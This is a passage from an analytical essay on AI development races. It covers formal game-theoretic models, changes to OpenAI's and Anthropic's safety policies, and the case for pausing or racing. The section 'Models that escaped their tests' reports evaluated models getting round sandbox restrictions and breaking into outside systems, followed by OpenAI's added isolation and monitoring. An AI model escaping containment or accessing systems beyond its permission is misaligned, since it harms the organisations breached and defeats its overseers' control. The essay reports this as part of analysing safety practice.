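The *probability* of disaster still affects the decision, because a developer whose system is misaligned wins no prize. In this example, if π falls from 0.5 to 0.1, moving first no longer has any advantage. An accident could therefore weaken the incentive to race if it convinced people that the system was much less likely to work, but it would not change the incentive if it only made them expect a worse catastrophe.

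The model also includes a developer that thinks it is more careful than its rival. If it puts the probability of alignment at 0.6 for its own system and 0.5 for its rival's, it expects moving first to also reduce the chance of disaster by 10 percentage points. This adds 100 to the advantage of moving first when H is 1,000 and 1,000 when H is 10,000, so greater fear of catastrophe gives the developer more reason to hurry. Both competitors can reason this way, although they can't both be right about who is more careful.

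All these calculations assume that if one state holds back, the other deploys, so a state can't avoid the harm by holding back. But if both waited, neither would suffer a disaster and each would get 0, which is far better than −460. While deployment has a negative expected value, the two states are therefore in a trust game, where each would wait if it were sure the other would too. The size of the harm doesn't affect the choice between moving first and moving second, but it does affect the choice between deploying and waiting together. This is why Roussel and colleagues, who let states choose between racing and pausing, find that a sufficiently terrible disaster can make both pause.

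An essay from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, says that Washington and Beijing are both trapped in the suicide region. The algebra can't establish that, because it only shows what states would do if they faced these payoffs and each expected the other to go ahead. Both conditions need separate evidence.

The size of the disaster affects a team's choice in the 2013 model but not in the preemption model, because moving first adds risk only in the 2013 model. There, the runner-up can overtake the leader only by being less safe, so a team that fears disaster has a reason not to overtake. In the preemption model, the rival would deploy an equally dangerous system anyway. But the difference disappears when the teams in the 2013 model are exactly level, because the safety the leader can maintain, D/e, is then zero for any enmity above zero, however much the teams fear a disaster.

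### One prize, one choice and a price for safety

Both models assume a race with one large prize. If the second state in the preemption model received an equal share, it would have no reason to hurry. Even a 30 percent share would raise the value at which it starts to race, from 20 to 50 in the example above. Several AI companies already sell competing systems, which suggests that second place can be valuable, though this might change if one company pulled far enough ahead.

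However, if several developers succeed, any of them could cause a disaster. In one version of Emery-Xu and colleagues' model, the loser's safety level matters as well as the winner's. Each state then has less reason to be careful, because some of the benefit of its caution goes to a rival that wins. When two equally matched states have no information about capabilities, enmity and µ are both 1, and the higher score always wins, the risk is 50 percent if only the winner's safety counts. It is 75 percent if both states' safety counts equally.

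In the 2013 model, each team also chooses its safety level once and keeps it until the end. Real developers can change course, and one reader objected that a laboratory might become much more careful once its leaders believed their work was dangerous. A laboratory might also become less careful if a rival caught up. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) studied repeated choices by 338 people playing in pairs. In each round, a player could develop safely and advance one step, or develop unsafely and advance one and a half steps for a higher immediate payoff. Unsafe choices increased the player's chance of a setback after winning or tying, to a maximum of 10, 60 or 90 percent depending on the group.

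The planned tests found no difference in unsafe choices between the 60 and 90 percent groups, and players' general attitudes to risk did not predict their choices. In exploratory analysis, players were more likely to choose unsafe development after their opponent had done so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, though this result was statistically significant in only some versions of the analysis. Both patterns fit the idea that people respond to their rival more than to the danger, but they need a new experiment to confirm them. The setback also affected only the player who had taken the risk, so the experiment provides little evidence about how people would treat a disaster that harmed everyone.

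The 2013 model also assumes that safety always slows development. If a precaution also made a system more reliable and easier to sell, a developer would have a reason to take it even in a race. Abraham and colleagues object that the model leaves out the incentives behind investment decisions. Its teams start with a fixed capability and do not decide whether the prize justifies spending more or entering the race at all.

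Armstrong and colleagues also assume that every team can make its system completely safe by giving up one unit of its score. A team that builds an unsafe system knows how to make it safe but is unwilling to accept the lower score. The model therefore leaves out the case in which alignment is close to unsolvable.

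## Has competition made developers cut safety in practice?

In the 2013 model, a team cuts safety because a rival might overtake it. Few real developers would announce that they had done this, but OpenAI and Anthropic have both written safety policies that depend partly on what their rivals do, and both have explained why.

### Promises that depend on rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) sets out the safeguards the company requires before it releases a model that could help cause severe harm, such as thousands of deaths. If another developer releases such a model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. To do so, it must rigorously confirm what the rival did, judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and publicly acknowledge the change. It must also stay more protective than the rival, "in order to avoid a race to the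 bottom on safety".

Suppose OpenAI's safeguards block 95 percent of dangerous requests, and a rival releases an equally capable system that blocks 40 percent. The last condition would let OpenAI weaken its safeguards until they block only 41 percent. The condition about overall risk might stop it sooner, but that condition becomes easier to meet as the rival becomes more careless, because anyone OpenAI refuses can go to the rival instead. (The preemption model likewise leaves harm that will happen anyway out of its comparison.) No company can use such a clause to be the first to cut safeguards. But if every developer had one, a single careless release could lead the others to weaken their safeguards to nearly the same level.

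Anthropic went further in February, when version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect and dropped a commitment to pause. Under earlier versions, according to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, the company had committed to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Anthropic now separates what it will do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do, citing a "collective action problem". It argues that if one developer paused while others carried on without strong protections, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". Chief science officer Jared Kaplan told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", according to PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development*.

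Anthropic still promises that, in some circumstances, it will delay models that could double the pace of AI progress. The last row of the table follows from what the first two rows leave out.

| Rivals close to such a model | Rivals' safety measures | Does Anthropic promise to delay if its own are too weak? |
|---|---|---|
| None | Any | Yes, for as long as it has a significant lead |
| One or more | Strong at all of them | Yes, until it at least matches them |
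| One or more | Weak or unknown at any of them | No |

The last row describes a close race against a rival that may be careless, the situation in which the formal models predict the most danger. Version 3.4, which Anthropic issued in July 2026, still has an appendix of commitments related to competitors.

Dropping a promise to pause does not necessarily mean dropping other precautions. Anthropic says it will maintain or improve its existing protections, and that it remains free to pause whenever it thinks it should (version history, Anthropic 2026). But its rivals can no longer count on it to pause, which matters a good deal if the companies are in a trust game.

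Competition also wasn't the only reason for the change. In the post announcing version 3.0, Anthropic (2026) gave three:

- Tests had not shown clearly whether models had crossed the danger thresholds, which weakened the case for action by the whole industry.
- The political climate had turned against regulation.
- One company might be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. For example, the research organisation RAND had described security against the most capable state hackers as "currently not possible".

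A company with no competitors would still face the first and third problems. Rivalry partly caused the second, since Anthropic says policymakers had come to prioritize AI competitiveness and economic growth.

OpenAI has been revising its rules too. Its 2025 framework required it to halt development of any model that reached the "Critical" danger level until it had specified adequate safeguards. By August 2026, its GPT-6 Astra model was close to that level in hacking ability, and *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a new framework was coming. Both companies started changing their rules as their models approached the point where the old rules would have applied. This could be because they wanted to escape a burdensome promise or had only just learned what it required. OpenAI had said in 2025 that it expected to update the framework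 before any model became Critical.

### Has testing become hastier?

OpenAI said it could now release better models more often, so its framework needed tests that suited "a faster cadence of model deployment". Every model the framework covers goes through automated tests. Slower investigations, such as laboratory studies or attempts by human experts to misuse the model, follow if the company's Safety Advisory Group asks for them. If the automated results stay below the warning level, the group can decide that no further work is needed.

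Automated tests aren't necessarily worse than slower investigations, and they can be repeated on every new version. But they measure stand-ins for a dangerous ability, and OpenAI uses those investigations to check that the stand-ins are reliable. If releases come faster than the checks, the company has to rely on unchecked automated results for longer.

Anthropic has already met this problem in assessing the risk from biological weapons. Its models pass most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low, but the passes don't show that the risk is high either. It therefore supported a large trial in a working laboratory. The results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Speed did damage here without anyone having to shorten the trial, because developers had too little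 time with each generation of models, as in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's halving argument.

Other lapses look more like ordinary oversight. In 2024, Anthropic reviewed its first year under the policy and found that some of its tests had left out basic techniques for getting a model to show its full ability, such as prompting it to reason step by step. These techniques take little effort, so a race is a poor explanation for leaving them out. The company had also finished one round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It extended the interval to six months to avoid "lower-quality, rushed elicitation" (drawing out what a model can do). The longer interval gives testers more time but also lets a model improve for longer between full assessments.

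People who know the companies well have made broader complaints. Alan Chan and Sam Manning, who have written a paper with leading researchers from OpenAI and Anthropic, told Fortune that on many occasions "internal safeguards have not been deployed" (Gioino 2026, *We can't trust them completely*). In November 2026 Axios reported on debates inside OpenAI and Anthropic, drawing on more than two dozen people familiar with them. According to a summary by Inc. Russia, some researchers feared that commercial interests and competition could influence release decisions, since a company that delays can lose customers and its technical lead.

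That is a fear about future decisions, and it doesn't identify a model that was released too early. Ya Libnan's *AI leaders beg* (2026), a reprint of a later Axios article, adds that many employees think their companies' most powerful internal models can no longer be released safely. The companies had not released those models, so the report is evidence of both danger and restraint. Outsiders can't settle the matter because the companies keep details of unreleased models private.

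### Models that escaped their tests

In July 2026, OpenAI models got around the restrictions on an internal evaluation and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Tom's Hardware's *AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem* reports that the models also reached government computer systems in Australia and Canada. Anthropic and Meta have disclosed that their models reached real organisations during evaluations too, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold*.

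Similar failures at three competing companies suggest a common cause. It may be competition, or all three may have underestimated what their models could do. OpenAI attributes its own failure to design. *Managing frontier AI risk* (OpenAI, November 2026) concludes that the company should not contain very capable models with sandboxes alone, which are closed computing environments that limit what a program can reach. OpenAI has since cut its training systems off from the live internet, and it uses teams of its strongest models to look for ways out. It also monitors every internal use in which a model has access to tools.

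The explanation covers which protection failed but not why the company relied on it. Managers might have wrongly believed the sandbox was strong enough, or they might have known it was weak and rushed ahead because better isolation would take time. In the Uber case, the disabled brake was evidence of competitive pressure only once investigators knew why the engineers had switched it off.

The new precautions can slow development. Constantin reports that OpenAI's monitoring adds about 20 percent to its use of computing power. A rival that skipped the monitoring could do about a fifth more development with the same chips, so a developer in a close race has a real reason to go without it. OpenAI adopted the monitoring anyway, though only after a serious breach.

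### Releases that companies held back

Companies have sometimes held back finished models despite competition. OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra because it needed more time to meet its safety standards, and it acknowledges that its new requirements "slow the pace of model releases". Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June 2026. Amodei later wrote that this had probably lost the company "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead", according to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*. In November he announced that Anthropic had also put off training its next model by at least six weeks, and said that no incident had prompted the decision.

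These cases count against the strongest version of the race argument, in which competition prevents developers from exercising any caution. They don't show that companies are as careful as they would be without rivals. Anthropic held Mythos back when, by Amodei's account, it led by several months, and the 2013 model predicts more caution from a clear leader. A sincere commitment to safety would produce the same behaviour. To tell the two explanations apart, we would need to see what the company does when a delay would put it behind its rivals.

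A delay is also hard to measure from outside. *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody beyond Anthropic saw the original date for the training run or will see the day it starts. Meanwhile the company kept releasing products, including new versions of two models on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. The paper nevertheless argues that Anthropic did delay something, because its share prospectus mentioned the delay and a false statement there would carry legal risk. The prospectus also warned investors that safety measures "could slow our capability gains relative to competitors". This admission is useful because it shows Anthropic treating caution as a competitive disadvantage when addressing people with money at stake.

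### When talk of a race helps to create one

Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause because it expected that rivals might press ahead with weak protections, a danger it said "has not yet arisen". If every developer drops its promises in advance like this, each will see the others dropping theirs and conclude that it was right to expect a race.

Claims that no one can slow down alone may have the same effect. Around the time Anthropic dropped the pledge, its chief executive and the head of Google DeepMind both suggested that no company could slow down without help from regulators, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. Later that year Anthropic delayed a training run without any new law. Their claim was therefore too broad, though the delay was short and they may still be right about longer ones.

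Anthropic's strategy also depends on taking part in the race. The company hopes to start a "race to the top" by showing that responsible practices are workable, so that market pressure leads others to copy them. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi objects that this encourages rivals to race towards superintelligence as well as towards better practices, and that the best practices available are still far from adequate. He adds that a company could set the same example from second place.

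There is some evidence that the strategy works as intended. OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar safety policies within months of Anthropic's first one in 2023. Amodei says that when new recruits chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies then become much more interested in the practice. So competition can also raise standards, at least for precautions that employees or customers notice and value. It does less to encourage expensive internal safeguards that nobody outside the company can see.

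The companies' statements about competition deserve some skepticism, because blaming rivals is a convenient way to explain giving up an expensive promise. Max von Thun, who directs Open Markets Institute Europe, told Tom's Hardware that he thinks many of the companies' safety concerns are genuine, but that they also face cheaper competitors whose models anyone can download and run. A September report from Mozilla put those models only about four months behind the leading American ones. A company facing such competition could benefit from slowing everyone down even if it did not fear catastrophe.

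### How to tell competition from carelessness

If a missing safeguard would have taken an afternoon and nobody thought of it, carelessness is a likelier explanation than competition. Competition becomes more plausible when the safeguard would have taken a month or a fifth of the company's computing power, although managers without rivals would also be reluctant to commit that much.

Timing would be better evidence of whether competition is responsible. If it is, testing should get shorter when a rival is about to release a strong model and longer when the company is well ahead, whereas carelessness should produce lapses in both situations. To check this, investigators would need the planned and actual dates of each release, the hours spent on testing, and any requests from testers for more time. They would also need to compare several companies, because one rushed release could have many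 causes.

Honest disagreement about risk is harder to detect, because a leader who thinks a model is safe may make the same release decision as one who is afraid of losing. Written risk estimates from before the decision would help distinguish the two. If the executives recorded a much lower risk than their safety staff did, they may have sincerely disagreed. If both groups recorded the same high risk and the executives went ahead because a competitor was close, the race would be the better explanation.

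The two safety policies could eventually supply some of this evidence. OpenAI has promised to say so publicly if it lowers its safeguards because of a rival. Version 3.0 of Anthropic's policy requires the company to publish a comparison with its competitors if it judges the industry-wide risk to be high and justifies going ahead partly by the danger that other companies' systems already pose. If that argument plays a major role, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate oversight body, must both approve. Either disclosure would link competition to a particular decision, unlike general complaints about the race. A lack of disclosures would be weaker evidence, because each company decides whether its own conditions apply.

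## Can fear of catastrophe stop a race without an outside rule?

A disaster that destroyed a developer's rivals would probably destroy the developer too, so even a selfish competitor has a reason to slow down. In the preemption model from *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that reason has no effect because the rival deploys anyway. But developers in that model can only move first or second, while real developers can see what a rival releases, slow down, and speed up again if the rival doesn't slow down too. Fudenberg and Koh ask whether two profit-seeking firms with these options could keep to a safe pace without a government forcing them to.

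### What restraint costs two firms

Each firm in the model sets its own speed, and the safety threshold described earlier advances at a fixed fraction, g, of full speed. Whenever the more capable firm is above the threshold, both firms face a *hazard*, λ, the rate at which disaster strikes. A hazard of 0.02 a year means roughly a 2 percent chance of disaster in the coming year. A disaster permanently ends both firms' profits. Until then, a firm's profit rises with its own capability at rate α and falls with its rival's at a smaller rate, β. If both race at full speed, each firm's profit therefore grows at a rate of α − β a year.

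Suppose the hazard is the same at any distance above the threshold, and the firms start level with each other and with the threshold. They could race forever, or they could *pace*, which means advancing together along the threshold at speed g, without danger. If the firms discount future profits at rate r, then for each dollar of current yearly profit:

- racing together is worth 1 / (r − (α − β) + λ)
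- pacing together is worth 1 / (r − g(α − β)).

Both firms therefore prefer pacing, or are at least indifferent, when

λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β).

The right-hand side is the profit growth they give up by pacing. If g is 0.5 and α − β is 0.04, they give up 2 percentage points of growth a year, so they prefer pacing once the hazard passes 0.02. (These numbers and the ones below are illustrations. Nobody has measured α, β or g for the AI industry.)

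### Why firms that prefer restraint may still race

This comparison treats the firms as making one joint choice. Whether either firm would depart from the plan alone depends on α and β separately. If α is 0.10 and β is 0.06, and both firms slow to half speed, each loses 5 points of growth because its own capability rises more slowly, but regains 3 because its rival's capability also rises more slowly. A firm that slows alone loses the 5 points and regains nothing. Fudenberg and Koh therefore find a second cutoff at (1 − g)α, which is 0.05 in this example.

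| Hazard per year | Chance of disaster in ten years of racing | Which plans are equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.02 | Below 18% | Racing, but not pacing |
| 0.02 to 0.05 | 18% to 39% | Both racing and pacing |
| Above 0.05 | Above 39% | Pacing, but not racing |

The lower cutoff is the same as in the joint comparison. A firm that breaks away and races sets the frontier by itself, so it faces the same danger as in a joint race and earns at least as much. So if racing together is worth more than pacing together, nothing can keep a firm at the slower pace.

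In the middle row, both firms would rather pace, but each is right to race if it expects the other to race regardless. Fudenberg and Koh give an example, with different numbers, of a firm that is slightly ahead and exactly on the safety threshold. Racing at once is worth 0.345 to it. Slowing down until its rival catches up is worth 0.340 if the rival will then keep racing, but their formulas give 0.370 if the rival will then pace too. The danger is the same in both cases, and only the leader's expectation about its rival differs. Pacing can last if, for example, each firm plans to pace as long as the other does and to race forever after any breach.

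Above the upper cutoff, a leader would gain by pausing at the threshold for a while, even if it expected its rival to race past. The rival would still be below the threshold while catching up, so the pause would give both firms a period without danger. A firm exactly level with a racing rival cannot create such a period by pausing, because the rival would push the frontier forward anyway.

The table also shows that racing would still be the better choice for both firms at a hazard of 0.019, which implies a 43 percent chance of disaster within thirty years. Firms would accept this danger because they discount distant profits and would lose only profits in a disaster. Fudenberg and Koh note that pacing would be easier to sustain if firms took any of society's losses into account.

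Firms give up more by pacing when safety progress is slow. If g were 0.1 instead of 0.5, pacing would mean nearly stopping, and the cutoffs would rise to 0.036 and 0.09. The firms would then prefer pacing only if ten years of racing carried more than a 30 percent chance of disaster. So someone who thinks alignment is very hard has an additional reason to expect a race.

It also matters when the firms start to worry. A capable system stays dangerous during a pause, so firms that wait for safety to catch up lose growth and remain exposed. With a hazard of 0.03, as in the middle row, and a discount rate of 0.10, the formulas imply that two level firms will pause only if safety will catch up within about 2.6 years. If the wait is longer, they keep racing, though they would have paced if they had started from the threshold.

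### When states weigh the prize against the disaster

Firms that lose only their profits are a poor model for governments, which may care about national survival. Roussel and colleagues model two states and allow the harm from a disaster to exceed the value of winning. Each state either pauses, which makes its system completely safe, or races and faces an assumed 15 percent risk of losing control if it wins. They base the 15 percent on surveys of AI researchers, which asked about several kinds of bad outcome. A state that pauses develops more slowly but can still finish first.

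The choice depends on the harm from losing control, C, measured in multiples of the value of a safe win. It also depends on the size of the leader's advantage, how much better winning is than losing safely, and how uncertain the technology is. When the technology is more uncertain, a lead gives less assurance of winning.

Suppose that the two states are level, the winner takes everything, and uncertainty is 0.1, one of the values that Roussel and colleagues use. If both pause, each has an even chance of a safe win, so pausing is worth 0.5. If one races while the other pauses, its extra speed raises its chance of winning to about 82 percent, but 15 percent of those wins end in disaster. Racing is then worth

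0.818 × (0.85 − 0.15C),

which equals 0.5 when C is 1.59. A state that trusts its rival to pause will therefore pause too if losing control would be at least 1.59 times as bad as a safe win would be good.

A state that expects its rival to race needs a far stronger reason to pause. Pausing lowers its chance of a safe win from 42.5 to 18 percent but lowers the chance of disaster only from 15 to 12 percent, because the racing rival will probably win. Pausing is worthwhile only if C is at least 8.86.

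The same formulas give different results when one state is ahead. Racing adds 0.15 to a state's effective capability, so a leader with an advantage of 0.2 would still be slightly ahead if it paused while the other raced.

| Outcome | C if the states are level | C if the leader is ahead by 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Both race ("Preemption") | Below 1.59 | Below 1.35 |
| Both would pause if each trusted the other ("Trust") | 1.59 to 8.86 | Does not occur |
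| The leader pauses and the laggard races ("Subversion") | Does not occur | 1.35 to 3.56 |
| Both pause ("Safe Harmony") | Above 8.86 | Above 3.56 |

Close rivals thus benefit most from assurances about each other. When there is a clear leader, trust matters less, because the leader can risk pausing whatever the laggard does. But the laggard may still race, because it has its best chance of winning while the leader is paused.

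A smaller prize or a less predictable technology makes pausing easier. If a state that lost safely kept 30 percent of the winner's payoff, the thresholds for level states would fall from 1.59 and 8.86 to 0.81 and 5.91. Doubling the uncertainty instead would lower them to 0.76 and 2.16, because sprinting would be less likely to win the race.

If C includes human extinction, a government that values its country's survival might easily put it above 9. If it also accepted the 15 percent estimate, it would pause out of self-interest, even if its rival kept racing. The model therefore doesn't explain why self-interested states would race.

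Part of the answer may be that, as Roussel and colleagues acknowledge, states act on the harm they perceive rather than the actual harm. The researchers argue that perceived harm is rising. In one poll, 64 percent of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until it was demonstrably safe and controllable. Twenty-eight countries signed a declaration on the dangers of frontier AI in 2023, and several governments then set up AI safety institutes. These are signs of concern, but signing a declaration is much easier for a government than giving up a lead. The model also treats each state as a single decision-maker, whereas a president facing an election within four years may care more about short-term results.

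### Is racing against a state's own interest?

Katzke and Futerman argue that the case for racing is self-defeating. They grant its two main assumptions: that the first state with superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act to protect their own survival. But they argue that a state would have to get past three dangers to benefit from winning.

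Racing for a decisive advantage could lead to war. Such an advantage would have to overcome a rival's nuclear deterrent, so a nuclear-armed rival would see the project as a threat to its existence and might attack the data centres before it was finished. The racing state could avoid this if its rival didn't understand the technology, but then there would be no race. It could try to keep the project secret, but this is unlikely to work at such a scale. The rival might also hold back because it expected to win, but this would require so close a race that neither side had time to spare for safety. The leader would also lose its advantage if the rival could steal the research, but preventing theft would give the rival more reason to attack.

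The state might also lose control of the system. Katzke and Futerman argue that a decisive advantage would require AI to improve extremely quickly, because other states could keep up or intervene if progress were gradual. Very rapid improvement also leaves the least time to develop methods of control. If the state did keep control, the few people in charge of the system would have as great an advantage over their own country as over foreign ones, and could end democracy at home even if the country had entered the race to defeat authoritarianism.

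They conclude that states face a trust game, but one of their examples shows how easily restraint can fail. Suppose the United States thinks that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent risk of losing control, and that China is 20 percent likely to build it if the United States doesn't. If the United States considers Chinese dominance as bad as losing control, it will build the system, because 10 percent is less than 20. Chinese leaders could reason the same way about the United States.

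Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also question how much winning the race is worth. A small technical lead may not give military dominance, because factories still have to turn better AI into weapons. Rivals can copy or steal leading models, and sabotage could slow the leader down. A sudden burst of AI-driven progress might widen the lead, but it would also make humans more likely to lose control of the winning system. Having already cut the payoff for mutual racing to 1, they therefore lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, the same as for mutual restraint.

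In Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's table, if the rival holds back, a state gets 3 whether it races or not. If the rival races, the state gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is therefore never worse and sometimes better, so a state with any doubt about its rival would still race. This is a weaker result than their statement that racing is no longer the dominant strategy suggests. A trust game would need a payoff below 3 for racing alone. They offer reasons for a lower figure, since extinction may be much worse than a rival's dominance and cooperation would bring further benefits, but their table at this stage includes neither.

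### The case for racing to stay ahead

Supporters of racing can accept nearly all of these dangers. Their best reply is that if a rival will race anyway, most of the danger will arise whatever their own country does, and holding back would only let the rival win. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it is certain its rival will race regardless.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a safety argument for having a lead in a 2024 essay that Rendall and colleagues discuss. He wrote that "a healthy lead gives us room to maneuver", because the leader could use part of that lead for extra alignment work at the most dangerous stage. The leader could also negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength.

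The formal models give this argument some support, since they suggest that a large lead could be safer than a tie if the leader is careful. In the 2013 model, a larger lead lets the front team take more precautions. In the table for Roussel and colleagues' model, a leader that is 0.2 ahead pauses against a racing rival once C reaches 1.35, whereas a state level with its rival does not pause until C reaches 8.86.

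It is hard to get such a lead and then use it for safety. Racing for a lead may prompt the rival to race harder, which keeps the gap small. Rendall and colleagues point out that Aschenbrenner's plan requires China to refrain from starting a preventive war, and then either to accept American terms or to lose its government without intolerable harm. The plan also requires a US government that wants to use its lead for safety. They note that the Trump administration has called for global dominance in AI but has shown little concern about alignment.

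They also doubt the premise that China is already racing. China has not imposed the secrecy and technology controls of the nuclear arms race, and much of the talk of a race comes from American companies and officials. The United States has also repeatedly loosened its controls on exporting advanced chips to China. However, the chief executive of the Chinese company Alibaba has announced a roadmap to superintelligence with more than $53 billion of investment. If no all-out race has begun, a state may start one by assuming that its rival is certain to race.

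### Why racers might not respond to the danger

A high race-driven estimate combines the claims that racing is very dangerous and that developers will race anyway. The first claim makes the second harder to believe. Ben, in the earlier example, put the risk of catastrophe in a race at 60 percent. If he expects it within ten years, that is a hazard of about 0.09 per year, well above the level at which racing stops being an equilibrium in the illustration of Fudenberg and Koh's model. If the two firms agreed with him, they would have reason to slow down. Ben has to explain why he expects them to race anyway, and the remedy depends on his explanation.

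Leaders may think the risk is lower. Rendall and colleagues expect many policymakers to dismiss superintelligence as science fiction while it remains theoretical. Smaller disagreements about the risk matter too. In the example with two evenly matched states, suppose racing brings the same gain in speed but a leader puts the risk at 5 percent instead of 15. Disaster would then have to be about 6.8 times as bad as a safe win is good, instead of 1.59 times, before that leader would pause when the rival does.

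Credible tests and public reports of accidents could correct such beliefs, but they would have to convince even the least cautious developer. Rendall and colleagues call this problem the *unilateralist's curse*. If each of five developers has a 20 percent chance of mistakenly judging a dangerous system safe, and their mistakes are independent, there is a 67 percent chance that at least one goes ahead. Better information may therefore not be enough without a rule that also binds the most optimistic developer.

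Racers may instead know the risk but bear little of the loss. More evidence about the danger would then do little, and the remedy is to charge them for the risk they impose on others. Suppose each firm in Fudenberg and Koh's model also had to count a disaster as a loss of ten years' profits, at the rate it was earning when the disaster struck. With a discount rate of 0.10, both firms would prefer pacing once the hazard reached 0.011, rather than 0.02. A fine after the event couldn't achieve this, because a disaster on that scale might leave no firm to pay it or court to collect it. Firms would have to pay beforehand, for example through compulsory insurance or a tax on dangerous development.

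Some officials may fear defeat as much as extinction. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who compare this attitude to the Cold War slogan "Better dead than Red" and think it could lead officials to accept a double-digit risk of losing control. Telling such officials that the risk is high may not change their minds, but a believable promise that the loser would keep its security and share the benefits might.

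Racers may also want to stop but distrust their rivals. How much trust they need depends on what they would gain from shared restraint. With the payoffs in Katzke and Futerman's trust game, where shared restraint is worth 10, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is at least 11 percent likely to do the same. If shared restraint were worth only 3, that threshold would rise to 50 percent. These payoffs are arbitrary, but they support Katzke and Futerman's point that checks on an agreement don't have to be perfect. A way to observe each other's behaviour would do more to help distrustful rivals stop than another warning about extinction.

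Finally, a developer may race because it can hide its progress and expects to be far ahead before anyone reacts. It may understand the danger and correctly believe that its rival is holding back, so neither warnings nor reassurance would stop it. Early disclosure of what it has built internally would change its decision, because its rivals could then respond before it gained a large lead.

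## How much would a rule binding every developer achieve?

If fear of catastrophe doesn't stop developers from racing, a government could set the same limit on how fast each of them develops AI. In Gan's model of three equal laboratories, racing carries a 75 percent chance of catastrophe, a figure Gan assumes at the outset. A common limit lowers the risk to 6 percent but lengthens development from 18 months to nearly six years. These numbers illustrate how the incentives work and aren't forecasts.

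### How the model works

The model covers a *takeoff period*, which starts when AI can fully automate coding and ends when it outperforms top human experts at virtually all intellectual work. In a race, each laboratory uses 50 percent of its computing power for capability research, 5 percent for safety research and 45 percent for serving customers. Its total computing power doubles every six months, regardless of how it is used.

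Capability rises from 0 to 1 over the period. Quadrupling the computing power spent on research only doubles the speed of research. But AI also helps with the research, so the same chips produce progress ten times as fast at the end of the period as at the start. Racing laboratories take about 15 months to reach 0.5 and only 3 more to reach 1.

Meanwhile, safety research builds up a stock of knowledge that makes every later system less dangerous. At the 5 percent share, a year of research cuts the danger from a given system by about 64 percent. The danger at any moment is

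hazard = (state hazard + step hazard × speed) × e^(−safety knowledge).

State hazard comes from having a system in use, and step hazard comes from building a stronger one. Gan adds up the hazard over the whole period to get a total, H, and the probability of catastrophe is 1 − e^(−H). An H of 1.39 gives a probability of 75 percent.

Delay adds safety knowledge but also months of exposure. Gan calls the net reduction in H from one more month of delay the *value of a month*. At racing speed it is 0.083, so if all three laboratories took a month longer, the risk would fall from 75 to about 73 percent. In the main version of the model, the value of a month falls as development slows.

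The laboratories also compete for a prize for commercial leadership, which makes up half of what they stand to gain if they avoid a catastrophe. Finishing a year ahead of two rivals that are level with each other raises a laboratory's chance of winning it from 33 to 55 percent. A catastrophe at any laboratory wipes out the gains of all three.

### Why a laboratory refuses a delay that would help them all

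If one of three evenly matched laboratories took a month longer, it would receive its payoff a month later, which would reduce its expected payoff by 0.25 percent at the discount rate Gan assumes. Its chance of winning the prize would also fall from 33.3 to about 31.7 percent, which would reduce its expected payoff by another 2.5 percent. The total loss would be 2.75 percent.

In return, the danger falls by only a third as much as it would if all three laboratories waited. The laboratory will therefore wait only if a third of the value of a month is at least 2.75 percent, so a month must be worth at least 8.25 percent.

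For any number of laboratories, N, the condition for waiting is

V/N ≥ r + κ(N − 1)π/N, which simplifies to V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)π.

Here V is the value of a month, r is the monthly discount rate, κ measures how much a month's lead improves the odds of winning, and π is the prize's share of the industry's total gain. Gan calls the right-hand side the racing hurdle. With N at 3, r at 0.25 percent, κ at 0.075 and π at 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75 + 7.5, or about 8.3 percent a month.

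A common rule delays all three laboratories together, so none of them loses ground to the others. They also get the full reduction in danger from a month's delay, so they gain from waiting whenever V is above r, which is 0.25 percent. If another month would reduce the danger by 5 percent, each laboratory would refuse to wait alone, but the benefit to the three together would be 20 times their loss from the delay.

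### What the rule changes

The table shows where the laboratories end up under different arrangements. Safety research gets 5 percent of computing power in every row. (Gan's formula for arrival dates gives the 37 months in the third row.)

| Arrangement | Share of computing power for capability research | Takeoff period | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Laboratories race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
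| Common rule that may cause at most 12 months' delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
| Laboratories compete for the prize, but each counts all the danger it adds | 3.1% | 37 months | 33% |
| Laboratories choose separately, but speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule without a time limit | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

A research share of 0.06 percent is close to a halt. Under Gan's formulas, the laboratories then take about 64 months to get halfway, mostly by waiting for their computing power to grow. The second half, where he places three quarters of the danger in a race, still takes them less than five months, compared with three when racing. The risk falls because they start the second half with four more years of safety research, which makes any given system at least 70 times less dangerous.

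This depends on safety research producing results at the same rate for nearly six years, and on lessons from weak systems applying to much stronger ones. If researchers ran out of useful things to learn from the weak systems, the remaining risk would be well above 6 percent. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* criticises fixed research shares for adding most of the extra time at low levels of capability, whereas time is more valuable later, when the danger is greater and AI can help more with safety work.

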